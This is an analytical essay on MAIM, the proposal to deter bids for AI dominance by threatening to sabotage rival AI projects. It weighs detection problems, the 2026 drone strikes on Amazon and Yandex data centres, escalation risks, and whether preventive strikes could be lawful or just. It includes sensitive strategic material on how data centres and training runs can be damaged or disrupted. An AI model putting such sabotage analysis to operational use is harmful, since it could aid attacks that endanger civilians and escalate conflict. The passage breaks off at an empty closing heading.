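Defenders of MAIM, the proposal to deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, reply that large training runs still need large sites. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article, who seems to have worked on the original proposal, wrote that states can already watch and cripple any project that needs many chips in one place. Delaney accepts in his later analysis for IAPS that compute is currently very centralised.

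This answers only half of Arnold's objection. Suppose a rival has 20 data centres big enough to train a frontier model and runs its most dangerous project in one of them. Satellites could find all 20, but the attacker would have to bomb the 19 harmless sites as well or guess which one to hit.

Spies could shorten the list. Delaney expects China to follow American technical progress closely, because American companies probably can't keep its spies out. Arnold thinks American agencies have a harder job because China keeps a close watch on its citizens and requires its leading AI firms to assist the government, although many of these firms publish their models. He also warns that a state might fake signs of slow progress to avoid sabotage.

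A spy who can confirm what a project is doing may also be able to copy its model. The commenter counts such theft as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. For a government that fears domination, theft would be far safer than a missile strike, if it had enough chips to run the stolen model. Theft would not help a government that fears nobody can control the model, because it would create a second copy.

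### An ambiguous warning

Arnold imagines that American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Suppose analysts also notice that a new data centre has its own power station and that several well-known researchers have stopped publishing. All three signs fit a secret superintelligence project, but also a cloud company that is worried about export controls, needs reliable electricity and has told its staff to keep commercial secrets.

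Suppose the analysts had put the chance of a secret project at 10%. If such a project would produce all three signs 80% of the time, and ordinary business would produce them 30% of the time, seeing all three raises the chance to only about 23%. An attack based on this evidence would destroy an ordinary cloud service more than three times out of four. But officials who waited for better evidence might miss a real project.

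Arnold and Delaney disagree about how much time a rival would have to act. Arnold thinks a breakthrough could come before the rival's agencies understood what was happening. Delaney thinks a transition over months or years is more likely, which would give China time to notice and respond. He adds that a much slower transition might never give the leading state a decisive advantage. An attack therefore makes sense only if progress is fast enough to threaten such an advantage but still leaves the rival time to detect it.

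A red line is supposed to spare governments some of this guesswork. Each of the obvious candidates has problems:

| Possible red line | Could a rival see it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More than a set number of chips at one site | Fairly well, from satellites and purchase records | Most large sites do ordinary business, and better methods need fewer chips |
| A training run above a set size | Only with spies or inspectors | Harmless and dangerous runs can be the same size |
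| AI systems doing all AI research | Only from inside the company | Companies approach it gradually |
| A dangerous ability, shown in tests | Only if the developer shares the results or spies get them | By then the model already exists |

In the stockpile example, only the first of these lines would let Washington act on what it could see, and following it would be a mistake if China was building a cloud service.

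A rival can also approach any red line in small steps, which Wildeford and Delaney call "salami slicing". If the United States adds a little computing power every month, no single addition seems worth a war. The commenter replies, much as Hendrycks and Khoja do, that fully automated AI research would be a recognisable change and slow enough to sabotage, and also expects governments to revise their red lines and discuss them with one another.

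Delaney also replies that vague threats can work. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never fire. Vagueness may make a rival more careful, but it does not help the threatening government decide whether a stockpile of chips calls for an attack.

Delaney also suggests that a state could show where its limits lie by starting with minor sabotage and increasing it slowly, which would leave time to negotiate. For this to work, the victim has to know who did it and why. If a training run fails mysteriously, its owners cannot tell from the failure that they have crossed a foreign government's red line.

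### What the Gulf strikes damaged

Data centres are fairly easy to damage once an attacker has chosen a target. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third site in Bahrain. *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), an Associated Press report published by WTOP News, quotes Amazon's account of structural damage, lost power and water damage from firefighting. The sites had guards, fences and cameras to keep out intruders, but these do not stop drones.

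Amazon groups its data centres into "availability zones", physically separate clusters that can take over from one another. After the strikes, two of the three zones in the Emirates were seriously disrupted, according to Securiti's *Major Service Disruption*, a copy of Amazon's status notice. The disruption affected rented computers, file storage and databases. The third zone kept running, but some of its services faltered because they depended on the other two.

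Amazon's recovery forecasts quickly got worse. On 2 March it expected full recovery to be "many hours away", according to Arab News' *Amazon’s AWS reports outage after UAE data center struck by ‘objects’*. By the next morning it expected recovery to be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). After an update at the end of April, Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reported that customers should expect several more months of disruption. In April Amazon also lost a second zone in Bahrain, which made its whole service there unavailable.

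In mid-September Amazon gave up on restoring access to its Bahrain facilities and to one of its three zones in the Emirates, according to *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters story in The Times of Israel. Amazon had tried every way of recovering the data that customers had left in Bahrain, where it said the damage was worse than its system of backup zones could withstand. It said its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027.

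Six months after the strikes, some of the buildings were still unusable, but most of their work had moved elsewhere. In its notice for the Emirates, copied by the outage tracker StatusGator, Amazon said that most customers had restarted their operations in other regions from backups or from data they could still reach. In an undated statement about Bahrain, it said that a large number of customers were already running their applications from other parts of the world.

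The Revolutionary Guards said they had struck the Amazon data centre in Bahrain to determine the role of such centres in supporting American military and intelligence activity against Iran, as the Russian site Mail.ru's *В КСИР заявили об ударе по дата-центру Amazon в Бахрейне* reported. In July they said they had destroyed Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles in reprisal for American strikes on an unfinished Iranian nuclear power station. AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain* noted that nobody had independently verified the July claim. Iran did not claim to be stopping a future AI in either case.

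### A closer test in Russia

Ukraine's attacks on the Russian internet company Yandex in October 2026 are better evidence about AI, because they hit sites where the company trains its models. On 8 October drones shut down a data centre at Sasovo that held two of Yandex's three AI supercomputers, according to *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026). The next day they damaged another data centre at Kaluga. Antoniuk's *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (2026) reports that they then shut down a third at Vladimir. That site held the remaining supercomputer, according to Infobae's *Ucrania golpeó tres centros de datos de Yandex y desató apagones digitales* (2026).

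Reports disagree about the damage. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on an investigation by the website T-invariant, claims that all three supercomputers stopped indefinitely. It says that cleaning the servers could take half a year and replacing their Nvidia chips under sanctions could take years. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reports Yandex's statement on 26 October that all three machines were unharmed, that the company had moved them to safer places, and that they would train models again once back online.

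Both sides have reasons to distort what happened. But Yandex's own account implies that the supercomputers were still off 18 days after the first strike, so the attacks interrupted training even if they broke none of the chips. If the company's account is right, the attacks did not destroy the chips, which would have been the hardest part to replace.

### Why stopping a machine does not end a programme

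A training run is harder to move than a bank's website. It needs thousands of advanced chips working together, and few places have that many to spare. A strike on the right building could therefore stop a run for longer than most of Amazon's customers were offline. But developers regularly save copies of a model during training. If they keep those copies somewhere else, they may lose only hours or days of computation and can resume training once they find more chips.

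The researchers, their methods and any finished models would also survive the attack. Delaney lists killing leading researchers among the measures China might take, which shows how far a government might have to go to end a rival's ability to do research.

An attacker can realistically expect only to delay a rival's AI programme. CAISI estimates that China is about eight months behind the United States, so if a Chinese attack set American developers back six months, China would still be about two months behind. If the United States did the same to China, the gap would grow to about 14 months. If each did it to the other, the gap would stay at about eight months, and both would have damaged their economies without gaining anything.

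A delay could still help the attacker if it used the time to finish its own defences or to negotiate. It might also try to prolong the delay with further strikes. A financial analyst in the report on the Kaluga attack said that Yandex could shift some work to its other data centres, but not if the attacks continued. Ukraine could keep striking because it was already at war. A government that had promised its public one quick raid on a nuclear power would have to choose between letting the programme recover and fighting a long air campaign.

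### Who would back down?

Delaney breaks the forecast behind MAIM into three claims, each conditional on the ones before. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the possible attacker, though the same logic could apply with the roles reversed.

| Claim | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | Automated AI research could turn a small lead into a huge one | Nuclear weapons would still protect China | About 70% |
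| China will then attack, and delay American AI by at least six months | China would not trust an American promise to leave it alone | China would fear retaliation, and may expect to catch up | About 60% |
| The United States will then back down rather than risk a world war | Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | Leaders may think China is bluffing or refuse to look weak | About 60% |

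Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, which Delaney takes as the chance that threats or attacks of this kind slow AI development by at least six months. But the second claim, as Delaney defines it, already includes such a delay, so the first two alone give a 42% chance of one. The same figures imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down. Delaney does not calculate this figure, and a refusal need not mean war. Many of the attacks would be cyberattacks rather than missile strikes. Still, a government considering an attack should fear this outcome most, and on these estimates it is not much less likely than success.

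These percentages are one researcher's judgement, and he presents them as such. Changing each by ten points could move the final result from 25% to as low as 15% or as high as 39%.

Wildeford and Delaney expect threats against AI projects to be less reliable than nuclear deterrence. They list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work, including a clear red line, a visible attack and weapons that can survive to strike back. They judge that AI deterrence clearly lacks four of these and may lack the other three. One of the four, the ability to tell who has used AI to attack, matters less than they suggest, because a government threatening a foreign AI project needs to know whose project it is, and that is usually obvious.

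Their objection that the saboteur can also be deterred is harder to answer. They point out that the United States has hinted at a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so even sabotage without explosives could put China at risk. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

Defenders answer that deterrence needs only a credible risk, because no project is worth starting if a rival may destroy it. Suppose a company plans a $50 billion data centre and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that China will destroy it. The expected loss is $10 billion, which might persuade the company to build something smaller. But a government might accept the same risk, or a greater one, if it expected superintelligence to secure its dominance or survival.

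### How a fight might spread

The victim could retaliate by attacking the aggressor's data centres. According to Infobae, Russia had struck at least six Ukrainian data centres before Ukraine attacked Yandex. President Volodymyr Zelensky called the Kaluga strike "our tit-for-tat response". Ukraine retaliated in less than two months, though the two countries were already fighting a full-scale war.

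If China and the United States destroyed equal amounts of each other's compute, China would be hurt more. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute as China. If that is right, and each side destroyed an amount equal to half of China's compute, China would lose 50% of its compute and the United States about 3%. This gives China a reason not to start such an exchange, and to answer an American strike in some other way.

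China could use cyberattacks on American power, transport or finance, which would harm people who had nothing to do with AI. It could also act against Taiwan, which is close to its forces and where TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips. A blockade would make it harder for the United States to replace what it had lost, although China would lose access to those factories too. American leaders would then have to decide whether to fight for Taiwan in a crisis they had started over data centres.

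Fighting could also start in Taiwan. Delaney notes that this would make attacks on AI infrastructure on American soil seem less outlandish. Such attacks may be more likely during an existing war than as the start of one. Iran and Ukraine both attacked data centres during wars that had begun for other reasons, when most of the restraints on attacking were already gone.

Even an attacker that wanted to keep the fight small might fail to do so. Delaney points out that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces that an attack on it may look more hostile than its planners intend. If the data centres were also used to analyse military intelligence, their sudden loss might look like the first stage of a larger attack, and the victim's commanders would have to decide how to respond with less information than usual.

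Arnold describes another danger that could arise before either side attacks. Each government may fear that the other sees its AI programme as close to superintelligence and is about to attack it for that reason. Each then has a motive to strike first, even if neither had wanted to. A government that struck because it expected an imminent attack would be acting preemptively rather than preventively, although both governments might be mistaken about the other.

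### Driving the programme into hiding

Attacks have already made some owners more cautious and secretive. Yandex moved its supercomputers. After the Gulf strikes, the Emirates began considering whether to spread out a planned five-gigawatt AI campus and use underground or blast-resistant buildings. An Oracle executive told The National (*Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2026) that the company was reluctant to say where all its new centres were, in case "bad actors" found out.

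Work on more than $100 billion of major AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued since the strikes, despite higher insurance costs and some delays, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). The same report warns that large Western companies may reconsider if Iran attacks again. These are mostly commercial projects, which investors can move to safer countries, so they may be easier to discourage than a government programme that its leaders consider essential to national survival.

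A great power would have more reason to hide its programme, and more money to do it with. It might also speed the programme up, as Saddam Hussein did with his nuclear work after the raid on Osirak. After an attack, officials who wanted to go slowly would find it much harder to argue that the rival was not hostile, and private companies that had resisted government control might accept it in exchange for protection.

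Hiding a programme by training one model across many sites is less efficient, and Delaney points out that protecting it against sabotage takes effort, money and time, during which the attacker might catch up. An attack could therefore gain some time even if it drove the programme into hiding. But the attacker would also see much less of what the rival was building. If its analysts later saw the rival buying chips, they would have more reason to suspect a military purpose and less chance of finding out whether they were right.

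## Would such an attack be lawful or just?

A government that bombed a rival's data centres to gain a few months would have to justify itself to other states, including allies it might need in the war that followed. The law would be almost entirely against it. Philosophers are more divided, and a few accept preventive attack in principle, but only under conditions that hardly any real attack has met.

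### What the UN Charter allows

The United Nations Charter of 1945, which nearly every state has accepted, sets out the basic rules on war. Under Article 2(4), members must refrain from "the threat or use of force" against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. Under Article 51, they keep an "inherent right" to defend themselves and one another "if an armed attack occurs". Otherwise, a state needs authorisation from the Security Council or the consent of the country where it wants to use force.

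The ban covers threats as well as attacks. In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, advised that a threat to use force is unlawful if carrying it out would be. A government that promised to bomb any data centre training a superintelligence could therefore break the law even if it never attacked. This is awkward for MAIM, whose advocates want governments to explain clearly what would provoke them. Article 51 also requires states to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council immediately, and states don't report covert sabotage.

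The Council can act much earlier than a single state. Under Article 39 it may find a "threat to the peace" even when nobody has attacked anyone, and it can then impose sanctions or, if it thinks they would be inadequate, authorise force. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to peace, so it could presumably say the same of an AI that nobody could control. But such a decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, who include China and the United States. A party to a dispute has to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not when it votes on force, so either country could veto an attack on its own data centres.

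### How close must an attack be?

Many lawyers read Article 51 of the UN Charter literally and think a state may use force in self-defense only after it has been attacked. Others hold that the article's word "inherent" preserved an older right to act against an imminent attack. They usually trace that right to the dispute between Britain and the United States over Britain's destruction of the steamboat Caroline in 1837.

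In December 1837 rebels against British rule in Canada were getting supplies from an American steamer, the *Caroline*. British forces crossed the Niagara River, set the boat on fire and sent it towards the falls, and an American died in the raid. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It also had to show that its forces had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. Britain accepted this standard and claimed to have met it. A country would probably meet it if it bombed tanks the night before they were due to cross its border, but probably not if it bombed an unfinished tank factory.

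After the attacks of September 2001, the American government wanted a looser test for using force first. Its 2002 National Security Strategy argued that terrorists and "rogue states" could strike without visible mobilisation, so the United States had to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" and might act even without knowing where or when the enemy would attack. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (2006), in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, replies that this no longer requires an imminent threat, though it still uses the term. He argues that the administration was claiming a right to preventive attack under the more respectable name of preemption. Henry Shue (2005) similarly sees an attempt to separate using force first from committing aggression.

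The looser test did not become law. Britain joined the invasion of Iraq, but its attorney general had advised the prime minister that international law recognised no general right to use force against a danger that might arise in future. In its letter to the Security Council about the invasion, the United States relied mainly on the Council's earlier resolutions. Posner and Sykes (2005) argue in *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum* that widening self-defence against rogue states may be proper under certain conditions, but they present this as a change to the usual rule.

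A later argument is narrower and has more support. It would allow a state to act if it is about to lose its last chance to defend itself, because imminence depends on the opportunity to act rather than on how soon the attack will come. American officials used this argument to defend drone strikes on suspected terrorists. In 2017 the British attorney general accepted that the likelihood of another opportunity to act was relevant, along with the probability and scale of the attack.

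One of McMahan's examples shows the appeal of this "last window of opportunity". A man knows that an illness will paralyse him in a week. His enemy has made detailed plans to kill him once he is helpless, the police do not believe him, and he has nowhere else to go. McMahan thinks the man may kill his enemy now, because in a week he will be unable to defend himself.

But the example includes an enemy who has decided to kill. Most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, likewise accepted the last-window argument only where the other side is "clearly committed to launching an armed attack". On their view, a state may not attack merely because it is about to lose its last chance to stop a rival from becoming strong.

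### Osirak and Iran

Israel said it acted in self-defence when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Twelve days later, in *Resolution 487* (1981), the UN Security Council strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. All 15 members, including the United States, voted for the resolution, according to the Council's voting record. The Council noted that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, according to the IAEA, had so far complied with inspections, whereas Israel had never joined the treaty. It called the attack a serious threat to the whole inspection system, said Iraq was entitled to redress, and asked Israel to open its nuclear facilities to inspectors, but it did not impose sanctions.

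The members condemned the raid for different reasons. Britain's ambassador used the language of the *Caroline* and said there had been no instant or overwhelming necessity. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said her government thought the raid unlawful only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. By that reasoning, a raid after diplomacy had failed might have been lawful.

In June 2025 Israel told the Council that Iran's nuclear and missile programmes were an existential and imminent threat. It also argued that the two countries were already in an armed conflict, since Iran had fired missiles at Israel in 2024 and supported armed groups fighting it. The United States said it had acted in collective self-defence of Israel, to destroy Iran's ability to enrich uranium and stop it from getting and using a bomb. Iran called the attacks aggression and claimed its own right of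 self-defence.

The argument that Israel and Iran were already in conflict deserves some weight, because a state already defending itself does not have to justify every strike as if it were starting a war. But the two countries had not openly attacked each other's territory for more than seven months. The argument that an Iranian attack was imminent is weaker. Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law at the University of Reading, concluded on the first day that Israel's attack was almost certainly illegal, because there was no evidence that Iran had decided to attack Israel with a nuclear weapon it did not yet have. Israel's defenders reply that such a small country might not survive long enough to respond, which is a serious reason for fear but does not show that Iran had decided to attack.

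The attack of February 2026 is harder to defend. It interrupted negotiations, so force was hardly a last resort. If the first campaign had obliterated Iran's nuclear programme, as President Trump maintained, the programme could not have posed an imminent threat of attack. The aim of changing the regime also went far beyond what is needed to stop an attack.

### Applying the law to a rival's AI

If American officials believed a Chinese company would finish training the world's first superintelligence in three months, a literal reading of Article 51 would still forbid the United States from using force, because nobody had attacked it. A strike would also fail the *Caroline* test, since three months leaves plenty of time for deliberation. Bombing the data centre might be the last chance to stop the model, but the last-window argument would also require evidence that China had committed itself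 to an armed attack. Only the American strategy of 2002 seems loose enough to permit a strike, and it was written for terrorists and rogue states considered impossible to deter.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could treat a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war. Current law does not support this. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the only limits on how heavily a state may arm itself are those it has accepted. If building a nuclear weapon is not an armed attack, training a model that might later help to design weapons cannot be one.

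The fear that nobody could control the AI is an even weaker legal basis for self-defence, because a feared accident is not an armed attack. States do have a duty not to knowingly let others use their territory to harm foreign countries. A state that suffers such harm can demand an end to it, claim compensation and retaliate without force. International lawyers also recognise a plea of necessity, which excuses some breaches of law in the face of grave peril, but not aggression.

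The answer might change if an uncontrolled AI were already shutting down foreign power grids and its host government could not stop it. The United States and some other countries claim a right to attack armed groups abroad when the local government is unwilling or unable to deal with them. They could make a similar claim about a runaway AI, though many states reject this right even against terrorists. Either way, a state that used force would be responding to an attack already under way.

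### When is sabotage a use of force?

A government might hope to avoid these rules by using cyber sabotage instead of missiles. The experts behind the *Tallinn Manual* compare the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of ordinary weapons. They agreed that Stuxnet, which physically damaged Iran's centrifuges, was a use of force, but disagreed about whether it was grave enough to be an armed attack. Applied to AI, their approach gives roughly these results:

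| Operation | Likely legal status |
|---|---|
| Copying a model's files | Espionage, which is a crime in the victim's country but not a use of force |
| Corrupting a training run so that the developer has to start again | Probably not force, but it may violate the victim's sovereignty |
| Overheating and destroying thousands of chips | Probably force, and perhaps an armed attack |
| Cutting power to a region, with deaths in hospitals | Force, and very probably an armed attack |

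The second row is the most uncertain. A ruined training run could cost its owner hundreds of millions of dollars without physically damaging any chips, and governments disagree about whether such losses can ever amount to force.

The International Court of Justice holds that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, so the victim of a lesser one may not respond with force in self-defence. The United States has long rejected that distinction. If China destroyed some American chips, believing that this fell short of an armed attack, the United States might still claim the right to retaliate with missiles.

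Sabotage that falls short of force can still be illegal. A state may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make another state stop breaking the law. But they are allowed only if the other state has already broken the law, and training a powerful model does not break it.

### Is a data centre a lawful target?

Once fighting starts, both sides must obey the law of armed conflict, even if one of them was wrong to start it. An attacker may aim only at military objectives. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. China is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but it accepts the definition and reads it broadly enough to include industries that sustain an enemy's war effort. On that reading,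 many American data centres would also be lawful targets in a war.

A data centre used to pick targets for drones is a military objective during that use, even if a private company owns it, but one that serves only shops and schools is not. Many data centres have both military and civilian customers. An attacker may strike one of these only if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage, and must take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. Lawyers increasingly count foreseeable indirect harm as part of the harm to civilians, such as deaths in a hospital that loses its records.

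The attacker also has to find out what a site does before striking it. Iran's Revolutionary Guards reversed this order when they said they had struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain to determine its role in supporting the American military.

A half-trained model is a harder case because it does nothing for any army yet. The law lets an attacker consider an object's intended future use, so a hotel can become a target if an army has decided to turn it into a barracks. If there were orders to put the model into a missile defence system as soon as training ended, the data centre might be a lawful target. The possibility that the model will one day be useful to an army is not enough, since that is true of most advanced technology.

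The engineers inside and the researchers who design the models are civilians. Israel killed several Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, although most lawyers think designing weapons does not make a scientist a lawful target. AI researchers' work is even less directly connected to combat.

### Would a right to strike first cause more wars?

Laws can be too strict, so an illegal attack might still be morally right. Michael Walzer argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), probably the best-known modern book on the ethics of war, that the *Caroline* test is too narrow. He would let a state strike first against a "sufficient threat", which means that the enemy plainly intends harm, is actively preparing to do it, and waiting would greatly increase the danger. He thinks Israel met this standard in 1967, when Egypt had massed troops on its border and closed a strait to its ships. But he does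 not think a state may go to war merely because the balance of power is shifting against it.

If a rival were about to complete a superintelligence, waiting might well be dangerous enough to meet Walzer's standard for the risk of delay. But the attacker would also need evidence that the rival plans to do harm. Building a data centre is not such evidence, because a company would build the same one to sell software.

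David Luban (2004), in *Preventive War*, thinks there would be many more wars if most states followed a rule that let them go to war whenever fighting now looked better than fighting later. These wars would start in the situations where governments' judgement is worst, because nobody can accurately estimate a threat that is years away and people facing enormous stakes are seldom rational. The rule would also make rivals more dangerous to each other, since a state whose neighbour may attack it on a guess about its future has a new reason to attack the neighbour. Some governments would be dishonest about their fears, but these problems would arise even if all were honest.

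The usual answer is that fighting too few preventive wars can also be disastrous. *The "Bush Doctrine"*, an article on whether such wars can be justified, quotes Winston Churchill's view that statesmen deserve no credit for putting off a war that their country's safety requires. If Britain and France had attacked Hitler in 1936, they might have prevented the Second World War.

Luban partly agrees. He would allow a preventive attack on a rogue state, which he defines by its militarism, an ideology that approves of violence, a record of acting on that ideology, and a growing ability to threaten others. Hitler's Germany fitted this description long before 1939. He would let only the likely victim attack, so a third country could not use the danger to the victim as an excuse.

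Luban also limits what counts as a threat. In one of his examples, a state has a 10% chance of attacking each year, which gives it about a 79% chance of attacking at some point within 15 years (1 − 0.9¹⁵). Luban points out that the state probably has no present intention to attack, even though a strategist might call an attack nearly certain. The high total mostly reflects the chance that something will change. Forecasts about AI often combine yearly risks in the same way. A 10% yearly risk that China will use AI to subjugate others would not, by itself, show that China plans to do so.

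He excludes threats to prosperity too. Otherwise Japan could have justified its attack on Pearl Harbor, since it feared that the American navy would cut it off from the raw materials its economy needed. An American government that mainly feared losing the AI market to China could not justify an attack either.

Luban also rules out attacks on states whose dangerous conduct is not meant to hurt anyone. He worries that a rule without this limit would let countries bomb the largest emitters of greenhouse gases. The same limit protects a laboratory that might lose control of its AI. The limit is less convincing in that case, because climate change is gradual, while a superintelligence might kill everyone before other states could respond. Luban keeps his exceptions narrow to prevent needless wars, and a threat to all human life could justify another exception. But the attacker would still need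 good evidence that the threat was real.

### Can people be attacked before they have done wrong?

McMahan is more concerned with the people an attack would kill. He imagines a five-year-old whose genes make it more than 99% certain that he will become a serial killer. Society might have to lock the child up, but doing so would wrong him, because he has done nothing to lose his rights. The enemy who plans to kill the paralysed man has lost his rights, so McMahan calls him *liable* to attack, meaning that a necessary and proportionate attack would not wrong him.

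Most people killed in a preventive war are more like the child than the plotter. They are mainly soldiers on their bases, who may know nothing of the planned aggression and might have left the army before anyone carried it out. The leaders who plan it are rarely the targets. McMahan also thinks a state's intentions are much harder to predict than a person's, because they depend on many officials who want different things.

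McMahan nevertheless thinks a very strong case can be made for his favourite example, the Osirak raid, partly because Israel bombed the reactor on a Sunday, when the French engineers were away. He writes that nobody was hurt, but according to most accounts ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician died. He also assumes that Iraq wanted the reactor for a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer's findings make this doubtful, so Israel probably attacked people who were not yet planning to build one.

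An attack that destroyed AI chips at night, in a data centre with few staff, might kill far fewer people than an ordinary preventive war. It would still harm civilians who depended on the data centre, and more people would suffer if the victim retaliated.

If the people an attack would kill are not liable, the attack can be defended only on grounds of necessity, meaning that killing them would wrong them but prevent something much worse. McMahan argues in *The Conditions of Liability to Preventive Attack* that the harm prevented would have to be nearly apocalyptic, because the deaths in a war are certain while the harm it is meant to prevent is a guess. He concludes that preventive war would seldom if ever pass this test. The people it wronged would also be owed compensation.

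Some people think superintelligence is that kind of threat. If a strike lowered the risk of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save about eight million of the world's eight billion people on average. If it also carried a 2% risk of a nuclear war that killed 100 million people, it would kill about two million on average. On these numbers the strike looks justified. If it lowered the extinction risk by only a hundredth of a point, it would save 800,000 lives and look like a terrible mistake. Nobody can estimate these risks accurately enough to know which case applies, and a frightened government would be tempted to choose numbers that supported an attack.

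### Necessity, proportionality, success and last resort

Writers on just war usually ask whether force is necessary, whether its harm is in proportion to its aim, whether it has a reasonable chance of success, and whether it is the last resort. In 2026, a strike on a rival's AI would probably fail all four tests.

Force is necessary only if nothing less harmful would work. A government that fears domination could disperse its nuclear forces or copy the rival's model. If it fears an accident, it could offer to share safety research or limit its own work. It does not have to try every alternative before force becomes a last resort, because some might use up the time it has left. But it should have made a serious offer that the rival refused. China and the United States have barely begun to discuss limits on AI.

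An attack that delays the rival by a few months can succeed only if the attacker has a specific plan for using the time. Otherwise, it only postpones the danger and makes the rival angrier. Using the time to negotiate is unlikely to work, because a rival that has just been bombed is usually hard to negotiate with.

Proportionality depends on what the attacker is trying to prevent. Even a 1% risk of nuclear war is far too much to accept for the sake of keeping a lead in commercial AI. Preventing conquest could justify more risk, but earlier evidence suggests that nuclear weapons would still protect a large power from conquest. Preventing uncontrollable AI could justify the most risk, since nuclear weapons don't protect against it, but only if the attacker stopped building such AI too.

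### If one side may attack, why not the other?

Any principle that lets the United States bomb Chinese data centres must be one that Americans would accept if China used it against them. If a state may attack when it reasonably fears that a rival will soon have decisive power over it, China could probably invoke that principle first, because it trails in AI. American leaders who expected this might then strike before China did. A rule meant to protect each country from the other would therefore give both a reason to attack.

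Governments rarely notice when their reasons for using force also apply to themselves. McMahan recalls that the Bush administration gave three main grounds for calling the invasion of Iraq self-defence: Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, had recently fought aggressive wars, and used threatening language. Critics pointed out that all three were true of the United States, and Iraq turned out not to have weapons of mass destruction. In response to talk of bombing Chinese data centres, Global Times similarly asked why American media attack China for "harsh language" but ignore the most extreme voices at home. Its readers could ask the same question about its own treatment of nationalists in China.

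An advocate of force could accept the symmetry and argue that two frightened states may both be entitled to attack, just as two shipwrecked sailors who reach for the only lifebelt may both be blameless. This position is consistent, but it offers very little justification, because the attacker would have to admit that its victim had done nothing wrong and could justly have attacked first.

A better reply is that the two sides are not alike. Police and bank robbers both carry guns, but only the robbers are required to put them down. One state might want AI for conquest and the other for defence, or one project might be much more likely to escape control. A principle that allowed force only against the aggressive state or the reckless project would then not allow both sides to attack each other.

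To show that its rival's intentions differ from its own, the attacker would need strong evidence, such as orders to use a superintelligence against other countries, military units already training for that purpose, or a refusal of inspections that the other side had accepted for itself. Boastful speeches are weak evidence, and President Trump's remark that America must "dominate the future" would count against the United States. A record of aggression is relevant, but each country can list many of the other's wars and threats. McMahan notes that most people in most countries believe only their own threats are just.

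To show that one project was more dangerous, independent testers would need similar access to both and would have to find one much harder to control. A small difference would not justify an attack, just as a driver doing 100 miles an hour has no right to ram another for doing 110. If the attacker's project carried a 5% chance of disaster and its rival's carried 7%, both would have a duty to slow down, and neither would have the right to punish the other.

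The reply is strongest when the rival is a state like Hitler's Germany. But the governments that most resemble it today, such as North Korea's, have few advanced chips and are unlikely to build superintelligence first. China and the United States are the most likely to build it, and in their case the difference in intention is most disputed and an attack would be most dangerous.

### Who should judge?

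If neither government can be trusted to judge its own case, someone else could judge it, as Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004). They start from everyone's human rights rather than one country's security, and argue that preventive force can be justified only under rules that hold governments accountable.

Under their proposal, a state that wanted to attack would first have to make its case to the Security Council and agree to an impartial review afterwards. If the review found the attack unjustified, the attacker would face sanctions. States that had blocked an attack could also be sanctioned if the review found that it would have been justified. If the Council refused, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies, under similar rules. The philosopher Steven Lee disputed their argument, and in *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005)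 they defended the view that a suitable institutional process could make such force justifiable.

The prospect of a review would discourage a government from exaggerating. If President Bush had expected sanctions for being wrong about Iraq's weapons, he might have given the inspectors more time. After the invasion, searchers could check whether the weapons existed. Reviewers of an attack on an AI project would instead have to judge whether an unfinished model would have become superintelligent, and what its owners would have done with it. Seized files might reveal the owners' plans, but a government that bombs a data centre from the air would not usually obtain them.

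Enforcement would also be difficult. Other states seem unlikely to impose heavy sanctions on the United States or China for an attack that either considered vital to its survival. China would not accept a coalition of democracies as an impartial judge, because it could not join and might well be the accused. The scheme seems more workable for weaker states, whose AI projects are less likely to provoke an attack.

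### Would a treaty change the verdict?

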